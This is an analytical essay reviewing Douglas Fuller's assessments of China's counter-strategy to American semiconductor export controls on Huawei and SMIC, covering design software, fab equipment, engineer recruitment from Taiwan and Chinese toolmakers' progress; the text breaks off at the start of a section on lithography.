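# Douglas Fuller on China's counter-strategy to American semiconductor export controls

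## The American controls on Huawei and SMIC, and Fuller's argument in brief

Between 2018 and 2020, the United States tried in stages to cut Chinese companies off from American chips and chipmaking technology. Its main target was Huawei, then emerging as the world leader in 5G telecommunications equipment. It later targeted SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The Chinese government, Huawei and several foreign companies began looking for ways around the controls, and Douglas B. Fuller assessed how likely they were to succeed.

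Fuller is an associate professor at Copenhagen Business School with a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His book on Chinese technology firms, *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016), draws on 499 interviews over fifteen years, according to a podcast listing on Podbean. He still relies on interviews and promises his industry sources anonymity, so readers have to take some of his most interesting claims on trust.

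Fuller has written about the controls at length three times. The first was *Cutting Off Our Nose to Spite Our Face*, a November 2020 report for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose title reflects his opinion of the policy. His main argument is in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, an essay published in the journal China Leadership Monitor on 1 March 2021, less than six weeks into Joe Biden's presidency. He reassessed the controls in *Tech War or Phony War?*, published in the same journal on 30 November 2023. He is generally sceptical of Chinese industrial policy. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policy*, Georgetown University's notice of one of his talks, he found that such policy takes a lot of capital and raises production without much technological catch-up.

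### How a chip is made

Chipmaking has three stages. In the design stage, engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn an idea into code, which serves as a blueprint for the circuit. Nobody can design a modern chip without this software.

In a chip factory, or fab, machines deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, print the circuit pattern with light (lithography) and etch away what the design does not need. Fuller says these three steps are repeated fifty or more times, and advanced chips can require hundreds of rounds. The fab depends on both its equipment and the equipment makers, whose engineers help it raise the share of chips that work. The industry names each generation of the technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes. When Fuller wrote his essay, the most advanced node in mass production was 5 nm,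 and SMIC was at 14 nm.

The fab produces a bare die. In the last stage, assembly and testing, a factory packages the die to protect it and connect it to other components, and checks that it works. This stage also needs equipment, though of a less demanding kind.

Few companies now do all of this. Qualcomm in the United States and HiSilicon, Huawei's design subsidiary, design chips but own no fabs. Both have relied on foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the most important foundry, and SMIC is one as well. So a chip that American engineers design in America is often made in Taiwan, and the people who first aimed export controls at Huawei had not accounted for this.

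### ZTE and the wrong lesson

ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, had sold American technology to Iran and North Korea in breach of sanctions, and in March 2016 the US government put it on the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled American goods or software without a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and issues the licences.

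ZTE settled in March 2017 and came off the list, subject to a seven-year suspended penalty. After ZTE broke the terms, BIS activated the penalty on 15 April 2018. ZTE lost its supply of American chips, and for some weeks the company looked as if it might not survive. A second settlement ended the ban on 13 July. Fuller attributes the quick rescue partly to President Trump's wish for a trade deal with China.

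Officials who wanted to stop Huawei concluded that they could do to it what they had done to ZTE. Fuller thinks this was the wrong lesson. ZTE was weak at chip design and desperately needed foreign chips, while Huawei had HiSilicon, a formidable designer. The officials also did not understand how the Entity List worked, because they came mostly from the national security side of government, he writes, and were not lawyers who knew BIS's regulations. He bases this on a single interview from December 2019, but the rule changes over the next year and a half make it easy to believe.

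A footnote in Fuller's essay suggests another reason to distrust the parallel, though he does not develop it. The penalty that nearly put ZTE out of business in 2018 was a denial order, which banned supplying the company with anything subject to American export rules. The Entity List is milder because sellers can apply for a licence.

### Huawei's listing in May 2019

BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 countries and territories to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), it cited a 13-count American indictment of Huawei that included breaches of the sanctions on Iran, and said it would review licence applications with a presumption of denial. Fuller instead attributes the listing to the American military's wish to avoid depending, when operating abroad, on networks that the Chinese state might have compromised. Washington had had little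 success in persuading other countries, even South Korea, to keep out Huawei's equipment.

The listing covered only items already subject to American export rules, so it was less severe than it looked. Those items were American software, physical goods from the United States, and foreign goods containing more than a set share of controlled American content. Chips from Taiwanese fabs were usually not covered. Fuller explains that Qualcomm could design a chip entirely in the United States, have TSMC make it, and sell it to Huawei without permission, because the regulations dated from before companies spread production across several countries. American firms could do the same with chips from their own fabs abroad. In *Navigating the Chip War* (2023), a shorter article for a management journal, he mentions Intel's plants in Ireland, Israel and China and Micron's in Japan and Taiwan.

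The controls therefore first affected Huawei through software. Its phones lost Google's app store, which badly hurt their prospects outside China. Huawei also stood to lose its EDA tools as its contracts ran out. An industry source told Fuller that the contracts lasted one year and that the Commerce Department had rejected every application to keep supplying Huawei.

Even this would have taken a long time to hurt Huawei. TSMC could have kept making the chips that HiSilicon had already designed, and Fuller estimates that Huawei would not have needed new designs for about two years. After that, Huawei could still have bought other companies' chips, as it had ten years earlier, when it was already the third-largest maker of telecommunications infrastructure, behind Ericsson and Nokia.

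### The rules of May and August 2020

To close the gap, BIS rewrote the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The new version took effect on 15 May 2020, although Fuller calls it a proposal. It applied to both of the inputs Huawei needed.

- If Huawei designed a chip with EDA software that fell under American rules, the design itself now came under control.
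- If a foundry outside the United States made a chip to Huawei's design, and essential equipment in that foundry was the product of American technology, the chip came under control too.

The foundry then needed a licence whenever it knew that the chip was going to Huawei. TSMC's fabs were full of American equipment, so the rule applied to them, but only for chips that Huawei had designed. The rule also gave foundries until 14 September to deliver chips already in production (Federal Register, 2020), and Huawei rushed to place orders to build a stockpile.

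Huawei could no longer have its own chip designs made, but it could still buy chips designed by other companies. BIS addressed this on 17 August in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The control now applied regardless of who had designed the chip, if the item would go into anything that Huawei made, bought or ordered, or if Huawei was a party to the deal in any role, as purchaser, intermediary or end user. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*, pointed out that this covered a wide range of off-the-shelf products. BIS listed 38 more affiliates the same day, many of them parts of Huawei's cloud business. It also ended a temporary licence that had let companies continue some dealings with Huawei, and replaced it with a narrower permission concerned with cybersecurity.

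The controls still left a considerable loophole for a company willing to buy through intermediaries. A legal expert confirmed to Fuller in September 2020 that a supplier was liable only if it knew it was dealing with Huawei or with Huawei's supply chain.

### SMIC's listing in December 2020

BIS added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing evidence of dealings with China's military industry. Fuller describes the controls as limited to technology for 10 nm and below, which is right in substance but slightly inaccurate in law. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required suppliers to obtain a licence for every item subject to American export rules, whatever the node. The presumption of refusal covered only items "uniquely required" for production at 10 nm or below, and BIS would decide other applications case by case. On a plain reading,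 a machine that is also useful at 14 nm is not "uniquely required", so BIS would decide that application case by case too.

BIS also left SMIC out of the Foreign Direct Product Rule it had written for Huawei. The offshore gap that had let Huawei get chips therefore stayed open for SMIC to get machines. Fuller reports that SMIC obtained, without a licence, equipment that American companies had made in Southeast Asia and that could take it past the 10 nm threshold. The US government left this gap open for the Chinese foundry most likely to make Huawei's advanced chips, despite having spent fifteen months learning about the gap in Huawei's case.

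### Why Washington chose design software and equipment

Fuller thinks the 2020 rules were right to target EDA tools and fabrication equipment, where the United States was strong and China had very little capability.

American strength in EDA was close to total. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics had dominated the business since the 1990s and held about 73 percent of the world market in 2018. That figure is approximate because Fuller added Mentor's 13 percent, from one analysts' report, to the 60 percent that another report gave for American vendors. Mentor has belonged to Siemens of Germany since 2017, but its technology is overwhelmingly American in origin and American controls apply to it.

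Fuller gives several reasons why newcomers do not break into the market for chip-design software. Customers want tools for every stage of a design, from architecture to physical layout, but a start-up can usually afford to build only one good tool and then tends to sell itself to one of the three incumbents. Cadence and Synopsys each spend 30 percent or more of their revenue on research and development. The three incumbents also work with the leading foundries from early in the development of each new process node, so their software is ready when the node is. Rivals get access to the node only after it is finished, and that access is more limited.

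American firms also led the equipment market, with 52 percent of world revenue in 2018, against 27 percent for Japan and 17 percent for Europe. Three of the five largest makers of wafer fabrication equipment were American: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. American firms were the only suppliers of four types of machine, but Fuller's interviewees did not think these monopolies secure. Japanese firms and others could build all four machines given time, and fabs can do without one of them, a tool for cleaning up the edge of the wafer. Industry insiders guessed that Japanese suppliers would need about two years to fill the gaps.

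Some of these interviewees worked for American equipment makers, who had an obvious interest in saying that controls would only hand their business to Japan. But the industry's history partly supports them. In 2010 Applied Materials was far behind in one important kind of etching machine, and within five years it was among the leaders again. A Japanese company with a guaranteed customer might catch up as quickly.

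Lithography was the larger gap in American control. The United States has had no lithography maker of its own since 2001, when the Dutch company ASML bought the last one. Only ASML and two Japanese firms, Canon and Nikon, make the machines at a competitive scale, and ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that chipmakers need below 7 nm. Washington has some legal authority over EUV machines because their light source comes from Cymer, an American company that ASML owns. Fuller still concluded that the United States would need substantial help from its allies for equipment controls to work, but hardly any for controls on EDA tools.

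### The thesis of 2021

Given this difference between the two inputs, Fuller warned in the APL report that harsh controls gave Japanese, Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean firms a reason to supply Huawei with alternatives. He thought Chinese substitutes were very unlikely to succeed within five years, so Huawei would depend on those foreign firms. He expected the policy to weaken Huawei without driving it out of telecommunications, and to give American suppliers a reputation for political risk. He advised taking Huawei off the list or, failing that, granting licences.

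Four months later he was much less worried about the foreign firms. Trump had lost the election, and Fuller expected Biden to keep the controls about as they were or to loosen them. In the essay of March 2021 he named three constraints on China's counter-strategy:

1. China was very weak in the two technologies that the controls withheld, fabrication equipment and EDA tools.
2. The controls fell on too few companies to push other firms, Chinese or foreign, into helping to replace American technology.
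3. The United States and Europe were joining Taiwan and South Korea in subsidising chip production at home, which gave equipment makers other customers and so reduced the leverage that China had as a market.

The second constraint rests partly on a forecast of what Washington would do, so it was the most vulnerable of the three to a change in American policy. By Fuller's reasoning, wider controls would bring China more helpers, and in October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls from named companies to advanced chipmaking anywhere in China.

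## Stockpiled chips, indirect access and engineers from Taiwan

Replacing American machines and software with Chinese ones would take years, and Huawei needed chips in the meantime. It bought as many as it could before the deadline and looked for ways to keep using American design software. Chinese chipmakers were also hiring engineers from Taiwan, as they had for two decades.

### Eighteen months of chips

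Huawei ordered more than $10 billion of chips from TSMC in 2019. Fuller estimates that the stock it built up before the September 2020 cut-off might last up to eighteen months for certain chips, or until about March 2022. In the APL report he had estimated eighteen months or more, again only for some chips.

He does not name the chips or explain the figure. The omission matters because a phone business uses tens of millions of advanced chips and base stations need far fewer, so a stock that soon ran out for phones could have kept the telecom business going much longer.

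In either case Huawei needed a new supply before the stock ran out. The lawful way to get its own advanced designs made without American permission was to use a de-Americanised fab, one equipped so that American controls did not apply to it.

### How long a de-Americanised fab would take

Fuller works this out in the APL report. He starts from the two years that Japanese firms would need to replace the American machines. After that, a foundry would have to install the new equipment and get it working. Current and former managers at TSMC, SMIC, Huahong (another Chinese foundry) and SilTerra (a Malaysian one) told him that a fast Asian foundry needs six months to move the machines in and another six to nine months for testing and pilot production. So the total is:

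24 months + 12 to 15 months = 36 to 39 months

Fuller gives only the rounded result, "more than three years". If the work had begun in September 2020, the first chips would have arrived between September and December 2023, about 18 to 21 months after an 18-month stock ran out.

The two steps could overlap a little, since a foundry can install the machines that already exist while it waits for the others. But it cannot test the whole process until the last essential machine arrives, so overlapping would save six months at most, and Huawei would still have gone a year without supply.

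Otherwise the estimate is rather generous. It assumes that the foundry moves into an empty building (Fuller says East Asia has plenty), that Japanese firms start at once, and that TSMC or Samsung is willing to refit a production line for one customer that Washington is trying to ruin. Fuller thought government money might overcome these obstacles. China could pay to keep Huawei's chips in production, Taiwan and South Korea could back their national champions, and Japan could try to win back its old position in equipment. With this support, he wrote, the job might take "closer to two years than to six". The 36 to 39 months worked out above are consistent with that.

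A private industry study estimated the time at four to six years. Fuller was briefed on it but did not see the details. It seemed to him to assume that companies would act commercially, with only the usual subsidies. It also took a different route, in which the fab would keep buying machines for high-end inspection, process control and etching from American suppliers because those machines looked too hard to replace. The suppliers would build them entirely outside the United States, mostly in Southeast Asia.

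That route had a legal weakness because the 2020 rule depended on the use of American technology, so moving an assembly line to Malaysia would not by itself have exempted the fab. Fuller says only that Washington's broad reading of American content might make the plan harder than the industry had expected.

The stock was too small by all of these estimates, and no foundry outside China took on the project. Huawei presented a new advanced phone chip in August 2023, about when one would have been ready on Fuller's schedule. But the chip was made in a SMIC fab that ran on American equipment, which Fuller attributes to loose licensing.

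### Access to design software

Huawei could not stockpile EDA tools in the same way, because its contracts ran for a year at a time. It first proposed a "joint development" with STMicroelectronics, a Franco-Italian chipmaker, under which it would have used that company's licences. EDA licences clearly forbid such sharing, so the proposal failed. Huawei's investment arm then put money into Chinese EDA start-ups. Fuller thought these would take far too long to produce a full set of tools, if they ever did.

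Fuller thought it much more promising for Huawei to keep using the American tools through intermediaries with no visible connection to it. A representative of a small foreign tool vendor told him in July 2020 that at least one company on the Entity List already had such an arrangement. This claim rests on a single message, which does not identify Huawei. Fuller thought piracy was also feasible but riskier, since foundries might turn away a customer they suspected of it.

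The American vendors had a reason not to resist. They would lose some revenue if a customer stopped paying, but they could eventually lose their market if that customer financed a rival. Fuller therefore suggests that their smartest move might be to ignore the nonpayment and hope that Washington would relax the controls. He adds that the controls would cause so much ill will in China that the vendors would struggle to sue there anyway.

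Fuller was right that Huawei would find some way to keep designing chips. Its 2023 phone chip was a 7 nm design, produced four years after the Entity List cut off Huawei's legal supply of American design tools. But the chip does not show that he was right about how Huawei would do it. Huawei may have used American software that it had kept or obtained indirectly, Chinese tools, or a mixture. Fuller's 2023 reassessment is about equipment and does not address this question.

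### Whether Huawei survived

Fuller had forecast that the controls would "knock Huawei down" but not out. In his worst case, with strict controls and no de-Americanised fab, HiSilicon would die and Huawei would go back to buying other companies' chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article on export controls since the Cold War, collects more dramatic descriptions from the press, which called the sanctions a "lethal blow" that left Huawei "crippled", "kneecapped" or "decimated".

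Huawei's annual reports support Fuller. Revenue fell 29 percent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. The consumer business, mainly phones, lost half its revenue, partly because Huawei had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020. Sales to telecom operators fell by only about 7 percent. By 2024 total revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, 3 percent below its peak, and Huawei was still the world's largest seller of telecom equipment.

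So the controls did most of their damage to the phone business, which Washington had said little about, and relatively little to the base station business it was worried about. This fits the guess that a stock of chips lasts longer in base stations than in phones, though the accounts cannot prove it.

Fuller was less accurate about how Huawei would get by. Huawei did go back to buying chips for a time, and many of its phones used Qualcomm chips without 5G, which Washington had licensed, but HiSilicon survived. Fuller had written that Chinese fabs, then still at 14 nm, could not make Huawei's most advanced chips, but three years later SMIC was making them at 7 nm.

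### Taiwanese engineers and the rise of SMIC

SMIC needed skilled people as well as machines. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had been a research director at TSMC and then worked for Samsung, became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017 and led its work on 14 nm and 7 nm chips.

Fuller does not discuss the recruitment of Taiwanese engineers in his 2021 essay, his APL report or his 2023 reassessment. The omission is surprising because these engineers are central to his early work. His doctoral thesis explains how they made SMIC possible.

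Fuller's thesis, *Creating Ladders out of Chains* (2005), compares SMIC with an earlier state project. In the late 1990s the Chinese government spent about 10 billion yuan on a chip venture with NEC of Japan. NEC supplied the technology but trained each Chinese engineer in a narrow task and taught nobody how to run the whole process. When a potential customer asked the venture's engineers in 2003 about a process that was already far behind the frontier, they said he would have to consult their colleagues in Japan.

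SMIC, founded in 2000, hired people who had already run fabs elsewhere. It had 240 engineers from Taiwan in August 2001 and 470 a year later, alongside 700 to 800 local engineers. Its slogan was "one old one brings along two new ones", meaning that each veteran should train two juniors. The company had good reason to train local engineers, since they were cheaper and nearly all its operations were in China. Fuller calculates that, thanks to SMIC, China's lag behind the frontier in chipmaking fell from ten years in 1998 to one year in 2002.

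SMIC had no right to use some of this knowledge. Fuller thinks former TSMC employees "undoubtedly" brought know-how with them, though he means the kind engineers carry in their heads. TSMC sued SMIC, which agreed in January 2005 to pay $175 million over six years.

The lead did not last either, and by 2021 SMIC was again several generations behind TSMC. Experienced recruits can bring a company close to the processes they know, but the company then has to keep up as rivals develop new ones.

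Fuller credits SMIC's early success both to its engineers and to its being a "hybrid" firm, meaning that ethnic Chinese from abroad run it, it raises its money from foreign investors, and it bases its strategy and operations in China. Foreign investors expect a return, so a hybrid's managers cannot waste money as freely as a state company can, and the firm's commitment to China gives them a reason to train local staff. His evidence includes Grace, a rival founded at about the same time. Grace had a son of President Jiang Zemin among its backers and owed Chinese state banks $830 million in 2003, against SMIC's $480 million. It also had about 150 Taiwanese engineers, but it fell well behind SMIC in both technology and revenue.

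Fuller was harsher about the state in later work. In *China's national system of innovation and uneven technological trajectory*, a study of Chinese chip design, Fuller (2009) argued that strong ties to the state undermine the incentive to innovate. Fuller (2019), in *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, described an industry locked into expansion with low returns and limited improvement.

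### The hiring wave of 2019 and 2020

The best-known recruits of these years went to Quanxin (QXIC) in Jinan and Hongxin (HSMC) in Wuhan, two new companies that looked more like Grace than SMIC. Both had government money and were run by former TSMC executives. Each had hired more than 50 people from TSMC since 2019, according to *Chinese Companies Hire Taiwan Chip Design and Manufacturing Engineers*, the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's summary of a Nikkei Asian Review report. TechPowerUp (2020) reported that both were trying to develop a 14 nm process.

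Neither company produced a commercial chip. HSMC ran out of money, was taken over by the local government in November 2020, and told its remaining staff to leave in February 2021. QXIC stalled too. Fuller's theory of hybrid firms would have predicted trouble, since the two had experienced engineers but lacked investors who insist on results. Two failures cannot prove the theory, and a start-up aiming straight at 14 nm might have failed with any kind of owner.

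The figure of 3,000 Taiwanese chip engineers is much more plausible as the total working in China in 2019 than as the number who left that year. A newspaper story reposted in *The TSMC Thread*, a discussion on the Taiwanese forum Forumosa, gives about 3,000 as the total, out of some 40,000 engineers, and credits the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research. Global Taiwan Institute's *Luring the Phoenix* (2021) says China recruited 3,000 in 2019 alone, and TechPowerUp also treats the number as one year's loss. But SMIC alone had 470 Taiwanese engineers in 2002, so a total of 3,000 across the whole industry by 2019 is unsurprising, and losing that many in a single year would have been a crisis for Taiwan's chipmakers.

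Money was the main attraction for Taiwanese engineers. One who had worked for UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, joined a state-backed Chinese chipmaker that offered much higher pay, cheap housing and eight free trips home a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwanese engineers lured to mainland China as chip makers go into overdrive*.

### Departures and Taiwan's countermeasures

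By late 2022 some of these engineers were going home. The story reposted on Forumosa connects their departure with the growing technological conflict between the United States and China. Some had a more specific reason to leave, because the American controls of October 2022 barred American citizens and residents from helping Chinese fabs with advanced production, wherever the equipment came from. The ban applied to any Taiwanese engineer with an American passport.

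In *The Increasing Irrelevance of Industrial Policy in Taiwan, 2016-2020*, a 2022 chapter, Fuller attributes the return of Taiwanese manufacturing from China to Trump's trade war. He also warns that a broader separation of the American and Chinese economies could badly hurt Taiwan.

By then the Taiwanese government was trying to stop the recruitment. In May 2022, just after the legislature had added stiff penalties to the law on economic espionage, investigators raided ten companies in a week that were suspected of illegally hiring for Chinese firms. *Taiwan's MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022), a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, lists the chip designer GigaDevice among those under investigation.

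The cases continued in March 2025, when prosecutors in Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, accused ARK Semi and the storage company TIGO of illegally recruiting engineers to staff research centres. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that ARK Semi had hired 50 since 2020. Prosecutors have also accused Chinese firms of setting up shell companies in Taiwan and attracting engineers with higher salaries, according to TaiwanPlus' *China Poaches Taiwan Tech Talent Amid US-China Rivalry*. The penalties have not ended the practice, but it is harder to say whether they have reduced it, because more cases can mean either more recruitment or more policing.

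Chinese firms keep trying to poach people who know how to run a fab because it is now close to impossible to steal a modern chipmaking process without stealing the fab itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *China intensifies efforts to poach semiconductor talent from Taiwan, claims report*.

Chinese chip companies can also recruit from TSMC inside China, where it has fabs. Jamestown Foundation's *Star Hostage* uses a database of careers to trace staff moving between those fabs and leading Chinese chip companies, some of them on the Entity List. Taiwan's prosecutors, who can raid an illegal recruiting office in Hsinchu, can do little about a Chinese engineer in Nanjing who leaves TSMC for a local rival.

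## Building Chinese chipmaking equipment and design software

Engineers from Taiwan could help a Chinese fab run its machines, but most of the machines were American, Japanese or Dutch. To be safe from the controls, China would have to build its own machines and write its own chip design software. In November 2020, Fuller gave such an effort very little chance of succeeding within five years.

### Huawei's listing as the turning point

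The Chinese government had promoted chipmaking for three decades without paying much attention to equipment. Since 2014 its main instrument has been the Big Fund, a national investment fund that pays out in tranches. Seven equipment makers and seven materials makers together got 4.2 percent of the first tranche. Fuller thinks it made sense to build fabs first, because a new equipment maker usually has to sell at home before it can sell abroad.

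Fuller dates the change in these priorities to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Neither ZTE's near collapse in spring 2018 nor the 25 percent American tariff on Chinese chips that June had changed them. The Big Fund's second tranche followed in July 2019, with plans to spend far more on equipment, including lithography and wafer-polishing machines, and to concentrate the money on fewer firms. The fund also put 20 times as much into one EDA company, Giga-da, as the roughly 25 million yuan it had earlier put into Huada Empyrean, the leading Chinese vendor. That comes to about 500 million yuan for Giga-da.

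The timing partly supports Fuller. Two months is very little time to raise a national fund, so the listing probably affected how the money would be used more than whether it would be raised. A footnote in the APL report also mentions a view that the government began to take EDA seriously after ZTE was first listed in 2016.

Beijing went further after Washington tightened the rules in May 2020. State Circular No. 8, published that August, promised equipment makers tax breaks that the circulars of 2000 and 2011 had not offered. It also directed local governments to prioritize equipment, materials and design software (EDA) as well as high-end chips. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed to remove American technology from the whole supply chain, whereas the previous plan had concentrated on making chips in China.

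### The starting point

Chinese equipment makers received only 5 to 10 percent of China's spending on chip equipment in 2018. Most of what they made went to makers of solar panels and flat-panel displays, or to plants that assemble and test chips, rather than to chip fabs.

Fuller describes the three companies that American competitors and stock analysts thought most promising. NAURA, which the Beijing city government controls, sold less than $300 million of semiconductor equipment in 2018, when Applied Materials had revenue of more than $17 billion. AMEC, which former Applied Materials employees helped found, mainly sold equipment for making LEDs and had 1 percent of the market for etching machines, or about $80 million. ACM, which specializes in cleaning machines and has its headquarters in the United States, sold just under $100 million. Fuller thought the day when these firms would compete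 in the critical steps of chipmaking was "clearly a long way off".

Chinese vendors of chip design software had combined sales of $77 million in 2019, or 10 percent of the Chinese market. Only Empyrean had a complete set of tools, and it covered only the chips that drive flat screens and some analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound. For digital chips, such as phone processors, Chinese vendors had only some of the tools needed.

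### Why buyers stayed with foreign suppliers

A fab's profits depend on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A lower price does not make up for a machine that spoils more chips, so Chinese equipment makers could not win customers just by charging less. Analysts whom Fuller cites estimated that a Chinese machine would have to promise a yield advantage of 10 percent or more before a fab would switch to it. That is hard for a newcomer because the established suppliers have decades of experience in their customers' fabs, which a newcomer cannot get until somebody buys its machines.

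The problem is worst in process control equipment, which measures wafers and looks for defects. KLA, the American leader, collects data from its machines in the most advanced fabs and uses it to make its next machines more precise. A Chinese competitor whose machines are used only in older fabs has no such data. Fuller warns that Chinese equipment makers could be cut off from the rest of the industry and fall further behind.

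Chinese vendors of electronic design automation (EDA) software faced the obstacles that defeat most newcomers to the business, above all the need to offer a complete set of tools and the incumbents' early access to new nodes at the foundries. They were also short of developers, with about 300 between them against more than 5,000 at Synopsys alone, because good software engineers could earn much more at internet companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. Even if they had hired all of the roughly 1,500 engineers who worked for foreign vendors in China, they would have had only a small fraction of the worldwide EDA workforce of about 45,000.

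Market trends also put Chinese design-software vendors at a disadvantage. Fuller notes that Chinese chip design was consolidating into large firms, which could afford the American tools, and shifting towards digital chips, where local vendors were weakest.

### The all-Chinese fab

Huawei's most ambitious response to the export controls was a plan for a fab equipped by Chinese vendors. The state-owned Shanghai IC R&D Center was to run it, producing 28 nm chips by the end of 2021 and 20 nm chips by the end of 2022. The important chips in 5G base stations normally need 14 nm or better, but Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein, claimed that 28 nm would be enough.

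Fuller called this "bold and optimistic". He thought the loss of quality might leave Huawei with base stations that only the Chinese government would buy. He also found the plan vague about how much of the equipment would be foreign, and he cited an estimate that a fab using only Chinese equipment could not reach even 90 nm before 2026. Leading chipmakers had reached 90 nm in about 2003.

The two timetables are so far apart that they can hardly be for the same kind of fab. Huawei's dates were plausible only if the "Chinese" fab relied heavily on foreign machines, especially for lithography. Fuller's 2023 reassessment does not mention the project, and SMIC made Huawei's phone chip that year.

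### Gains at older nodes by 2023

By November 2023 Fuller had sales data from an unnamed investment bank. In that data, Chinese suppliers' share of domestic foundries' purchases of deposition machines rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022. How much a fab bought from Chinese suppliers depended heavily on what it made. The etching figures below are sums of the shares he gives for individual suppliers.

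| Buyer and period | Main products | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC, 2021 | Advanced flash memory | 21% | 10% |
| Huahong, January to October 2022 | Mostly chips at mature nodes | 38% | 14% |
| GTA, January to October 2022 | Power and analog chips | 87% | 53% |

GTA is state-controlled, and Fuller takes its purchases as a sign that the government was replacing foreign machines wherever it could. But Chinese imports of expensive foreign equipment surged in the third quarter of 2023, before the Dutch and Japanese controls took full effect, which suggests that fabs could not get those machines from domestic suppliers.

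Most of the Chinese gains were in less critical chipmaking steps. AMEC's etching machines did non-critical and semi-critical work at 28 nm but only non-critical work at 5 nm. In process control, Chinese suppliers did little beyond simple jobs such as inspecting wafers before processing. Fuller found no Chinese presence in the commercial lithography market.

### Counting machines and counting money

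Press reports in October 2023 said that Chinese suppliers had won nearly half of the equipment orders placed between January and August. Fuller obtained the original analysis, by the investment bank Huatai, and found that it counted machines rather than their value. This overstates the Chinese suppliers' share of spending because they mostly sell cheaper kinds of machines. The analysis also covered few fabs. The only SMIC plant it included was a very mature one in Shaoxing, and it left out CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory (DRAM).

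Estimates of the Chinese equipment share for 2025 also differ depending on what they measure. The most widely used figure is 35 percent, up from 25 percent a year earlier, which van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, attributes to the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 23.2 percent, up from 8 percent in 2021. 이 (2026), in the Korean newspaper report *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, explains that the figures differ because Chinese machines made up 35 percent of those installed but only about 23 percent of the money spent. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* calls the 35 percent a share of the market, which makes the Chinese position look stronger than it is.

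The Korean report treats the 35 percent as a share of all the machines already standing in Chinese fabs, but that is hard to believe. Suppose the number of machines grew by a fifth in 2025. For the Chinese share of the total to rise from 25 to 35 percent, 85 percent of the new machines would have had to be Chinese. The figure more likely refers to machines installed during the year. If so, the two percentages also give the relative price:

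(23 ÷ 35) ÷ (77 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.55

The average Chinese machine would then have cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

### The five-year forecast for equipment

When Fuller's five-year forecast period ended in November 2025, Chinese fabs were still spending about 77 percent of their equipment money on foreign machines, so he was right that China would not replace them. But the domestic share by value had at least doubled since 2018, in a much bigger market, and the leading Chinese companies had grown faster than his description of them suggested.

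CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that AMEC and NAURA each had about 5 percent of the world market for dry etching machines in 2024. That market was worth about $18.5 billion, so each had sales of about $900 million. AMEC's etching sales had been $80 million in 2018. NAURA's share of the world market for physical vapour deposition, one of the main ways of coating a wafer, rose from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024.

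Chinese firms had 12.6 percent of world sales of polishing machines in 2025, 10.2 percent in etching and cleaning, and 9.8 percent in deposition, according to CSET's update, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) reports that AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers running on over 220 production lines by June 2026.

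These results fit poorly with Fuller's broader view that close ties to the state weaken a firm's incentive to innovate. City governments are the main shareholders in both AMEC and NAURA, and NAURA began as a merger of state-owned companies.

Fuller's account of yields holds up better, but it assumed that buyers had a choice. American controls then cut Chinese fabs off from many foreign machines, and Beijing reportedly began to require chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity at home. TrendForce (2026) also reports a target of 70 percent for mature nodes by 2027. A fab that has to buy Chinese machines bears the risk to its yield, and the supplier gets experience it could not get before. The rising share of Chinese machines therefore shows that they work well enough to use, but not that fabs would choose them freely.

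The toolmakers' accounts suggest their growth has been expensive. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of the ten listed companies raised their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise with it.

Chinese toolmakers still largely lack equipment for the most advanced processes. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one atomic layer at a time, CSET found that Chinese firms had less than 1 percent of the world market in 2024. YMTC aims for 70 percent domestic tools but still depends on foreign ones for its advanced memory (Li, 2026, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*). *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) lists lithography and high-end metrology among the remaining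 gaps. Three years earlier, Fuller had found the least progress in the same two areas.

### Lithography

A lithography machine can print only down to a certain size, which depends on the wavelength of its light and on its lens. Fuller gives the formula in a footnote:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ lens size

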